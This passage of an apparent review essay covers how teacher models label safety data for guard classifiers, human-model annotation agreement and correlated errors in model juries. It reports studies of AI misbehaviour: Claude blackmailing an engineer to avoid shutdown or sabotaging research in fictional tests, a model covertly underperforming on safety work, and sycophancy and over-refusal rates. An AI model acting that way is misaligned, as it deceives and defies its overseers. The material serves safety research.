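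Their remedy is to keep the rules in a separate document, which the model can consult when a request seems to need it. The same Qwen3 model first learned to do this by imitating a much larger one. Its safety score reached 97.2%, but it still refused 15.0% of harmless requests. That figure fell to 4.3% only after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for answering them. Memorised rules therefore may not be the main cause of over-refusal. Imitation made the model over-refuse whether the rules were in its parameters or in a document, and directly rewarding it for answering accounted for most of the reduction.

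### Reasoning towards a known label

GuardReasoner is a clear example of the label condition because GPT-4o saw the gold labels before writing its traces. Liu and colleagues took 127,544 examples from four public datasets, about two-thirds of them from WildGuard's training set. GPT-4o wrote 460,659 reasoning steps for these examples, between three and four per example. Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to think step by step, make each step as small as possible, follow a set format, and keep the reasoning consistent with the conclusion. The last instruction left little reason for the traces to include doubts about a label.

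After fine-tuning students on these traces, the team moved to preference training on hard examples, which a student judged correctly only some of the time. To find more of them, they trained three extra students on different parts of the data and pooled the results, which gave about 15,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. Each pair has a weight in the loss:

$$\alpha = 1 + \mathrm{Norm}(k_{\text{incorrect}} - k_{\text{correct}},\, \gamma),$$

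where the two $k$ terms count the wrong and right attempts, and Norm rescales their difference to lie between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, an example that the student nearly always got wrong counts up to one and a half times as much as one it nearly always got right.

The finished 8-billion-parameter guard had an average F1 of 84.1% at detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which learned from labels alone, scored 82.0% and 63.3%. GPT-4o, the teacher, scored 78.6% when it reasoned step by step without the gold labels. The student can beat its teacher here because it has learned how these datasets assign labels. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because it declined to process an average of 37% of the items, which were counted as verdicts of "harmful" or "refusal".

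Their ablation gets closer to the effect of the traces. These are the F1 scores, in per cent, for the 8-billion-parameter student.

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard's data | 74.29 | 74.74 | 87.65 | 78.89 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 66.13 | 79.75 | 56.57 | 67.48 |
| Labels and traces, all four datasets | 80.35 | 80.03 | 89.64 | 83.34 |
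| The same, then preference training on its own hard examples | 80.92 | 80.35 | 89.51 | 83.59 |
| The same, then preference training on the pooled hard examples | 81.09 | 80.97 | 90.06 | 84.04 |

On the same four datasets, traces appear to add almost 16 points. Most of that gain arises because the label-only student did badly on refusals, scoring 31 points lower than a student trained on WildGuard's data alone. On harmful responses, the traces add 0.3 points. Something probably went wrong when the team mixed the datasets for label-only training, but the paper doesn't explain the drop.

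WildGuard is probably a fairer comparison. This 7-billion-parameter guard was trained only on labels, from one of the four datasets, and it beat Liu and colleagues' own label-only version by three points. Training on the traces improves on WildGuard by about 1.4 points before preference training and about two after it. This comparison is still rough because the two guards started from different base models.

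Liu and colleagues also tested whether people could use the traces to find faulty labels. Three annotators relabelled cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with a benchmark's label, and they could see GuardReasoner's verdict and explanation as they did so. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's average F1 rose from 84.1% to 91.0%. On harmful prompts, its score rose by 8.8 points, while Llama Guard 3's rose by 0.9. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the procedure favours GuardReasoner because the annotators reviewed only its apparent errors and read its explanations before relabelling them. Liu and colleagues concede that this kind of agreement is a crude measure of how well a trace explains a verdict.

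### The same good behaviour, with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison from training an assistant. The training sets all showed acceptable behaviour but differed in how much the model explained itself. The Anthropic study addressed agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something plainly wrong to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. In one fictional test, the model reads company emails showing that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can threaten to reveal the affair. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

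The researchers first generated similar scenarios, had the model respond, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it had resisted the temptation. Although this data closely matched the tests, training on it lowered the rate only to 15%.

The researchers then generated responses with an extra paragraph in the model's instructions, again kept only responses in which the model resisted the temptation, and removed the paragraph before training. This is a small-scale version of the policy condition. The most effective paragraph told the model to think carefully about its role, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to people. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data.

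The responses in both sets avoided the bad act, but those written under the extra paragraph more often discussed why. In one of them, the model reasoned that changing performance data would falsify records, called the measure inadequate, and planned to object through proper channels. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference in results, which stayed similar when the researchers cut the datasets they rechecked to 8,000 transcripts each. But some of the difference may come from what the student learned from the actions rather than the reasons, because a model told to argue openly against unjust rules will probably do more than decline to cheat.

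Kutasov and colleagues got the same result from a much smaller dataset that did not resemble the tests. In their "difficult advice" conversations, a user can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant helps the user think it through. The assistant does not face the choice itself. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to around 1%, while the scenarios that resembled the tests needed 85 million tokens to do the same.

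Claude wrote the data in six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, a written account of the values it wants Claude to have, into sections.
2. Devise situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Revise the message, with some guidance on how to improve it.
5. Write a reply under an instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Review the conversation beside the relevant section, and rewrite the reply to match it as closely as possible.

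Skipping the revision of the user's message made no clear difference. Without the final rewrite of the reply, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no training. The unrevised replies were also thoughtful advice written with the constitution in mind, so the quality of the reasons seems to matter. A developer whose teacher model writes traces without revising them might see little of the benefit.

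The student trained on the advice data also did best outside these tests, on an older version of Anthropic's broad automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, where Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. The score means less for Haiku 4.5 because Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5, which was also trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate close to zero but misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios.

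These experiments are the best evidence here that reasons help a student generalise, but they provide little evidence about outside teachers, because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the advice data and was the student. Kutasov and colleagues chose not to use the larger Claude Opus 4 as the writer because it was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. The reasons were also part of the reply the user reads, because the researchers had switched off the model's separate hidden reasoning.

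### Guards that don't write their traces out

An assistant's explanation often helps the person who asked, but a guard's usually goes unread because software acts only on the verdict. Several teams have therefore trained guards on reasoning traces and then removed the need for the guards to write traces themselves.

Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a guard called CoLaGuard on GuardReasoner's training data. They first trained the model to write full traces. They then replaced the written steps with latent ones, one at a time from the first, retraining after each replacement, until six latent steps had replaced the whole trace. In a latent step, the model produces no text and takes its own internal state, a long list of numbers, as input instead of the last token it wrote. The loss covers only the remaining text and the labels, so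 the latent steps have no target and take whatever form helps the model reach the right verdict.

Feeding the raw state back in worked less well because the model was trained on tokens as input. Sai and colleagues blended the state with a weighted average of the model's likely next tokens. Early in the latent training, the state's share of the blend fell from 100% to 60%. The blend raised macro-F1 (the plain average of F1 over the benchmarks) from 81.8% to 83.8%. GuardReasoner also scored 83.8%, but took almost 13 times as long per query. So, at least for accuracy, a guard doesn't need to write out its reasoning.

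The researchers also reduced the number of latent steps in the finished guard. It scored 82.4% with four steps, 82.3% with two, and 80.9% with none. Llama Guard 3, which only classifies, scored 75.6%. Sai and colleagues take the score without latent steps as a sign that training on traces helps by itself. It might, but Llama Guard 3 was trained on different data, and they didn't train a guard on their own data using only the labels. The rise from 80.9% with no latent steps to 83.8% with all of them is firmer evidence that extra computation before the verdict helps, though some of that difference could come from forcing the guard to skip steps it had learned to rely on.

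*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes some of the missing comparisons. Its guard, RealGuard, also replaces written reasoning in stages, first about the request, then about refusal, then about the response. The model determines when to stop, and the 8-billion-parameter version used fewer than two latent steps on average. The team took finished GuardReasoner models of three sizes and trained each further in several ways. The table gives the average F1 over the three tasks, in per cent.

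| Further training | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67 | 82.52 | 83.95 |
| Written traces | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Labels only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Latent steps, introduced all at once | 82.18 | 84.03 | 83.97 |
| Latent steps, introduced in stages | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

Students that kept writing traces scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than label-only students at two sizes and slightly lower at the third. Students trained with latent steps introduced in stages did best at every size. The gradual change may explain why they avoided the performance loss that DT-Guard reported when a student learned from traces on every example and then had to answer directly.

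Traces therefore seem to help a guard mainly through training and the additional computation, and little through the written words. The table can't separate the effect of traces from that of labels, because every student in it had already learned from GuardReasoner's traces. Qwen3Guard is the best comparison for a guard that outputs labels without reasoning. On the same benchmarks, its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 82.8% in strict mode and 84.5% in loose mode, while GuardReasoner averaged 84.0% and RealGuard averaged 84.9% over three runs. Qwen3Guard had different training data, but its loose-mode score suggests that a guard can reach this level without reasoning before each verdict.

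Removing the written trace also removes text that a person could inspect. RealGuard has a separate 1-billion-parameter model that writes an explanation on request, using the conversation and the guard's latent steps. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, judged 87.7% of the explanations for the 8-billion-parameter guard acceptable, and human reviewers mostly agreed with its judgements on a sample of 386. But when the explaining model was given only the conversation, 83.8% of its explanations were still judged acceptable, so most of them could be plausible accounts of the conversation rather than records of how the guard decided. Liu and colleagues describe one failure in which a fluent explanation supported a wrong verdict. Sai and colleagues warn that CoLaGuard may inherit biases from the traces it learned from, and that these may be harder to detect than in a guard that writes down its reasoning.

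## The case for human labels, and how closely models match them

Whether a teacher model writes bare labels or full reasoning, someone has to decide which verdicts are correct. Developers who want people to decide argue that "safe" is partly a value judgement. A good answer to the filing cabinet request will help many forgetful owners and perhaps a few thieves. Someone who knew how many of each would read it would still have to weigh the owners' convenience against the victims' losses, and no fact about the text determines how to weigh them.

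The people who will receive the refusals and suffer the harms also have a claim to make this judgement. They notice things that a developer's categories miss. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, asked 637 people whether AI-generated images were biased, sexually explicit or violent, and let them add comments. Many of the 5,372 comments raised other concerns, such as distorted faces, red paint that looked like blood, or a child who seemed about to fall. A teacher model that fills in only the three categories would not record these concerns.

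A single label also discards information. If 51 of 100 raters call one reply unsafe and all 100 call another unsafe, a majority vote gives both the same label, and the student model can't learn that the first is contested. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* separates three causes of disagreement: misunderstanding of the task, a vague policy, and differences in raters' values. Better instructions would fix the first and a clearer policy the second, but a conflict of values requires deciding whose view to follow.

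The researchers found all three in DICES, a public dataset of 350 conversations with a Google chatbot, each rated by the same group of more than a hundred people. They fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, and the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough. Judgments also differed between groups. For example, millennials were more likely than older raters to object when the chatbot responded warmly to a flat Earth believer and moved on. Most demographic groups flagged some conversations that the overall majority called safe, so training a student model on the majority's labels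 would leave out those objections.

### What human labels cost

Critics usually reply that human labels are expensive, distressing to produce and often inconsistent. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues estimated in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) that one crowd worker would need almost eight hours and about $130 to label 1,000 social media posts for five kinds of harmful content. Six language models each did the same job for between $0.05 and $8.97. The cost gap is wider in practice because developers usually pay several people to label each item.

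Much of this material is also unpleasant to read. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, note that models can label toxic text so that moderators don't have to read it. Comments in the image study suggest that such exposure affects people. Raters mentioned fear more often than any other emotion, and one wrote that a picture had given them the chills.

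Some inconsistency comes from carelessness. Before Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues tightened their entry requirements, crowd workers often gave the same answer, "true" or "false", to everything. But trained raters can be inconsistent too. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate course score chatbot replies one at a time and, on another occasion, choose between the same replies in pairs. Their scores agreed with their choices only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and the raters reversed their preference in about 12% of cases. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a more clearly defined task would probably produce more consistent answers.

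A model's help can reduce the expense of human labeling. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that experts recording details of news events accepted 60% of a model's suggestions and finished that step in 25% less time. The models were still far from replacing the experts. Suggestions also make the human labels less independent, since people tend to adopt them.

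### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. This share can be high largely by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each label 100 requests, each calls 90 of them safe, and they agree on 90. They therefore agreed on 85 safe requests and 5 unsafe ones. If they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about 82 requests, 81 safe (0.9 × 0.9) and 1 unsafe (0.1 × 0.1).

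Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters exceed chance, as a fraction of the most they could have exceeded it by. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from about 0.2 to 0.4 are "fair" and those from about 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". The low score here reflects a real problem, since both raters flagged only 5 of the 15 requests that at least one of them flagged. If each rater had called half the requests safe, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

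Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so a negative value means that raters agree less than they would by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal for rare kinds of harm. In the study of social media posts, pairs of crowd workers agreed 92% of the time on whether a post was satirical, but their average kappa was 0.16, because hardly any posts were satirical and most of the agreement was that a post was not.

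### Matching the average rater

A claim that a model "matches humans" can mean that it matches the average rater, an expert, or a written policy. Most people would probably label the cabinet request "safe". A burglary expert might worry about a particular method of opening the lock, and a policy might forbid all advice on defeating locks, whatever reason the user gives. A teacher model could match any one of these standards and disagree with the other two.

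The best-known test against the average rater is *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024), which compared five models of the time with 112 people who had each rated the same 350 conversations from DICES. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of people who called each conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the median person. GPT-4 did better than about four in five of the raters.

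This made GPT-4 a better guide to the crowd's opinion than a typical rater, but the average of three randomly chosen raters did better still, at 0.72. When Movva and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.95, so the crowd's opinion was stable and GPT-4's departures from it were more than noise. GPT-4 called 27 conversations safe that most raters objected to, and in 17 of those the chatbot had given innocuous-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. GPT-4 objected to 21 that most raters accepted, usually because the chatbot had repeated a stereotype or failed to condemn a hateful remark. A student model trained on GPT-4's labels would learn to be stricter than the public about stereotypes and more relaxed about advice.

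The result also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 scored 0.59 when it analysed the conversation before rating it and 0.47 when it gave only a rating, while the same change lowered the score of Llama 3.1 405B from 0.58 to 0.53. GPT-4 also couldn't predict which conversations one racial group would find more unsafe than another. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research from 2026 in which models also generally struggled to predict where people would disagree. A teacher model that can estimate people's average rating may therefore still be unable to supply the information about disagreement that averaging removes.

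Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues compared models with people on posts about the 2024 US election. Six models labelled nearly 100,000 posts, and 34 crowd workers labelled 1,000 of them, with three workers per post. Their headline figures were an average alpha of 0.70 among models and 0.62 among people. Both figures come from the highest-scoring groups in each category. This inflates the human figure more, because the researchers could pick from 193 small sets of human labels, and some would score well by luck. Across all the sets, human alpha was only 0.11 to 0.21 in four of the five categories. The table shows average kappas for four categories, which give a fairer comparison.

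| Category | Two people | Two models | Majority of models and majority of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

The models' labels matched each other far more closely than they matched people's, which could equally be due to shared errors or to better reading. The models' majority label was closer to the human majority than one worker's label typically was to another's. That comparison favours the models, because a majority of three is steadier than any one person. It still suggests that replacing a single crowd worker with a few models would lose little on conspiracy posts. Neither people nor models label satire reliably.

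If models agreed with some groups of people more than others, their labels would favour those groups. Brown and colleagues looked for this in four datasets of toxic, offensive or impolite text, using three models and three prompts for each. The models' agreement with different groups varied little, with probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, and the favoured group changed from one dataset to another. The models agreed slightly more with white raters on offensiveness, but slightly less on one of the toxicity tasks. The strongest predictor of agreement was how much people disagreed about the text, and the choice of model and prompt also mattered more than demographics. Human disagreement has this effect partly because no label can match everyone when people are split. The results suggest little broad bias by gender, race or education, but small average differences could hide large ones on particular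 subjects.

Newer models do well on the easy items, which are the majority. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour by AI models, six people checked Claude Opus 4.6's judgements of 90 replies, two to each reply. The model agreed with them 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (0.76). *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3 with three people on 80 samples of models' reasoning and answers. Agreement between models and people was at least as high as agreement among the people, with kappas of 0.71 for unsafe reasoning and 0.74 for unsafe answers.

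Agreement between human and automated labels falls sharply on harder items. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one person who couldn't see the automated labels agreed with 93 of 100 chosen at random. The same person agreed with only 15 of 25 on responses chosen because it was hard to tell a safe answer from a misunderstood question. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person classified 105 responses from three frontier models. The automated label matched on 67 of the 74 responses that this person classed as complying, refusing or asking for clarification, but on only 5 of the other 31. The paper attributes part of the disagreement to how its rubric handles mixed responses. Each study had only one rater, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with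 the first more often than the model did.

People probably find many of the same items hard. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, do the same. In the studies where the three researchers agreed most, the models matched one researcher on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed with each other, and on about 66% when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model disagrees with a human label, the disagreement shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. Their texts weren't safety data, but the same reasoning applies to borderline requests. None of these 2026 studies has close to the hundred raters per item in DICES, so they provide little evidence of how well current models match the public.

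### Matching an expert

Experts can disagree as much as ordinary raters, though developers often turn to them when ordinary raters might miss a danger. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four chatbots to invented users with mental health problems. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including potential harm, empathy and clarity about an AI's limits.

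The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on the eight points, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as a minimum. Disagreement was greater on grave subjects, where agreement matters most, though the differences were modest on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists' scores lay 0.602 points from their average on hallucinations, 0.598 where a reply might support suicidal thoughts, and 0.461 where it might punish behaviour linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

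In interviews, the first psychiatrist cared most about whether a reply could hurt someone, the second about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third about whether it suited the person's culture and circumstances. They disagreed most over how a chatbot should describe its limits. The third wanted an explicit reminder that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the replies a 2. The first was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the first gave a 4. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, and a student model trained on that score would learn a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

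The reliability figures are limited evidence, because three psychiatrists can't represent their whole field and many of their scores were bunched together. One psychiatrist's averages on the two harm measures were above 4.7 out of 5, and bunching lowers an intraclass correlation much as a very common label lowers kappa. The dispute over reminders also seems to come partly from a gap in the rubric, which a rule could close. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because it would force one expert to give up a defensible position. But a developer has to train the chatbot either to give the reminder or to leave it out, and a written rule at least makes that choice visible.

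The disagreement may not be limited to these three. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and the psychiatrists split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The researchers advise developers to keep each school's ratings separate and to send the most disputed cases for human review. Experts may agree more easily on a narrower task. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations about suicide risk with a rubric written for the task, and the paper concludes that the results support the reliability of its automated ratings.

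Where experts disagree, a model's agreement with "expert opinion" depends on which expert the developer asked. Even high raw agreement can be weak evidence. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model judging whether a counsellor's replies were harmful matched two experts on 78–87% of items, but the kappas were only 0.33 to 0.39. The model caught more than 90% of the replies that the experts called harmful. These figures suggest that most of the sample was harmful and that the model was poor at recognising the replies that weren't. A student model trained on such labels would tend to over-refuse.

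### Matching the written policy

A developer with a clear policy might want labels that follow it rather than the average opinion of the public or of experts. The labels should then follow even the parts of the policy that most people would have written differently. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez give the example of a player who tells another "you are awful at this". A games company might count the message as toxic because it disrupts play. A hate speech policy would allow it because it doesn't attack a protected group. A teacher model has learned many such definitions in training and may apply one of them instead of the developer's.

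Their full study, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), tested nine models on five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive text. The researchers first gave the models only the category's name and asked them to label texts. They then added the dataset's definition, some labelled examples, or both, and also tried tuning the prompt automatically. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and about one in five of the errors in which a model had stated more than 90% confidence.

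The researchers also gave the models definitions borrowed from other datasets. The models flagged fewer texts under narrow definitions and more under broad ones, but their stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong. A developer who pastes in the wrong policy therefore won't be able to tell from the teacher's confidence scores.

With a borrowed definition of hate speech, the models agreed with the datasets' human labels 82.6% of the time, slightly more than the 82.0% they reached with the datasets' own definitions. If another definition predicts the labels just as well, the labelers may not have followed their own instructions closely, as with the DICES raters who judged the user instead of the chatbot. Some of the "errors" that better prompts failed to correct could then be cases in which only the model applied the policy. The nine models, which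 included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, were also fairly old, and current ones may follow definitions better.

Clearer policies help both people and models. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task with sharper definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement (alpha) among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from the instructions, although the raters had rewritten them themselves and may have understood the new version unusually well.

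For a safety dataset, the same approach would have people label a small random sample, study their disagreements and revise the policy before a teacher model labels the rest. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and sending people the texts on which the models disagree, since those are most likely to expose gaps in the instructions. Clearer wording can remove misunderstandings, but when values conflict, as they did between the psychiatrists, someone has to choose the rule. At the crowd workers' rate of about $130 per 1,000 posts, three independent labels for each post in a 1,000-post test set would cost only about $390, though experts would charge far more.

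## Whether agreement between models shows that a label is right

Checking a teacher model's labels against people's takes time and money, so developers often run the model several times, or use a few different models, and keep the most common label. This removes some errors. But suppose a teacher treats any mention of a locked object as a sign of theft. It will wrongly label the filing cabinet request "unsafe" on every run, and a second model with the same tendency will give the same label.

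In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label messages to therapists for patterns of distorted thinking, such as taking the blame for events outside one's control. In one message, a mother described her five-year-old daughter hearing voices. When the prompt asked for the main distortion, GPT-4 answered in every run that the mother was blaming herself. GPT-4o found no distortion in any run, so at least one of the models was consistently wrong.

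### How a teacher contradicts itself

Inconsistency is still worth measuring, because when a teacher model gives the same item two conflicting labels, at least one label is wrong. Different forms of inconsistency need different checks.

| What changes | Example | How to measure it | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the run | The cabinet request comes out "safe" four times and "unsafe" once | Kappa across repeated runs | Keep labels that recur in four of five runs and set the other items aside |
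| The prompt's wording | The verdict changes when the options appear in another order | Share of verdicts that change | Settle on one wording, or keep only labels that survive several |
| The model version | An updated teacher flags requests that the old one passed | Label a fixed sample with both versions | Record the version, and relabel everything if the differences matter |
| The item, in a way that shouldn't matter | The filing cabinet is "safe" but a locked desk drawer is "unsafe" | Matched pairs that should get the same label | Add the missing rule to the policy and relabel both |
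| The trace and its own verdict | The trace favours the innocent reading but the label is "unsafe" | Have another model infer the verdict from the trace alone | Rewrite or discard the record |

Sharma and colleagues used the four-in-five rule. Across five runs, GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.78 at a low randomness setting, while GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.52 to 0.54 at a higher one. Because GPT-4's labels were more consistent, the rule discarded about 6% of the messages with GPT-4 and 25% with GPT-4o. In safety data, many of the discarded items would probably be borderline requests, which are the most important for training a guard.

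Checking a trace against its verdict can reveal specific errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited medical risk scores. GPT-4 had extracted facts from patients' notes, and a script had computed the scores from those facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the facts with the notes and redid the calculation. In one case the script had counted the same feature twice, and in another GPT-4 had recorded a physiologically impossible value, possibly by confusing albumin with haemoglobin.

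Developers can also train a model to be more consistent, but this may strengthen its misbehavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on open models that they had first trained to misbehave. One method pairs a plain question with a version containing a misleading cue, such as the user's own wrong answer, and trains the model to respond to both in the same way. Across the seven methods, training reduced cheating on tasks in 63% of runs. It reduced sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong arithmetic) in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse.

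Africa and Mani suggest that the cheating took many forms and broke down under pressure to be consistent, whereas agreeing with the user was a stable habit. A teacher's habit of flagging alarming words might be just as stable, though Africa and Mani didn't test labelling. The harm also depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions.

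### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three raters label requests as safe or unsafe, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.$$

Voting has cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that on half the items the three raters share a single judgement, perhaps because they learned from the same web pages. On those items the vote adds nothing, so the majority is right

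$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.972 = 0.936$$

of the time. If they share every judgement, the figure is 90%, and the developer has paid for two raters who contribute nothing.

Shared judgement reduces the accuracy of unanimous labels even more, and developers tend to trust those labels most. Three independent raters are unanimous on 73% of items, and only one in 730 of those labels is wrong. Raters who share half their judgements are unanimous more often, on 86.5% of items, but about one in 17 of those labels is wrong.

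Errors in repeated runs of one model, such as DT-Guard's, are much closer to being shared than independent, because the runs differ only in random word choices. Repeated runs also wouldn't expose a teacher that consistently did poor work. In "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on safety research without saying so, although OpenAI did not test annotation.

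### Juries of different models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far nine models from seven families make different mistakes. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as the gold label.

For every two models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, $\phi$, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated. With an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the votes of $k$ models carry as much information as

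$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

independent votes. For the three raters who share half their judgements, $\phi$ is 0.5 and the three votes are worth 1.5. Adding more models of the same sort helps very little, because at this level of correlation no panel can exceed $1/0.391$, or about 2.6 votes.

The nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli estimates that the same models would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of sentences the best model beat the panel, though a developer needs gold labels to know which model is best. When the models disagreed at all, the majority was wrong 37% of the time, which is a good reason to send those items to a person. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so agreement is only moderate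 evidence that a label is right.

Asking the models to reason before answering slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456, and lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%, so a panel that writes out its reasoning may be less independent than one that only votes. Kohli also tried weighting the votes, for example by each model's accuracy, but the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

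On Kohli's data, the errors of models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than those of models from different families, at about 0.44 against 0.39. At those rates, three models from one family are equivalent to about 1.60 independent votes, and three from different families to about 1.69. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. The evidence for this comparison is limited because the panel had only two same-family pairs, and the difference was larger on a task of choosing the better of two answers.

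A much larger study also found that models from the same family share more errors, and that models from different families still share some. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Sharing a developer added nearly 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added nearly 8. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. So replacing every juror with a better model may improve each vote but make the votes less independent.

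Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models, and Kohli deliberately included many items that had divided people. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli estimates that people's errors overlap less, and that ten human votes are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the gold label was the majority view of the same people.

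### Safety judges that use different definitions

These tests didn't use safety labels, on which a jury's members often disagree. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had seven automated judges label replies as harmful or safe, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only about 0.23. It fell to 0.095 on attacks that break a harmful request into smaller parts. The judges disagreed systematically because some looked for compliance with the request, while others checked the reply against a list of forbidden categories. A majority vote between such judges depends partly on how many of each kind the developer included.

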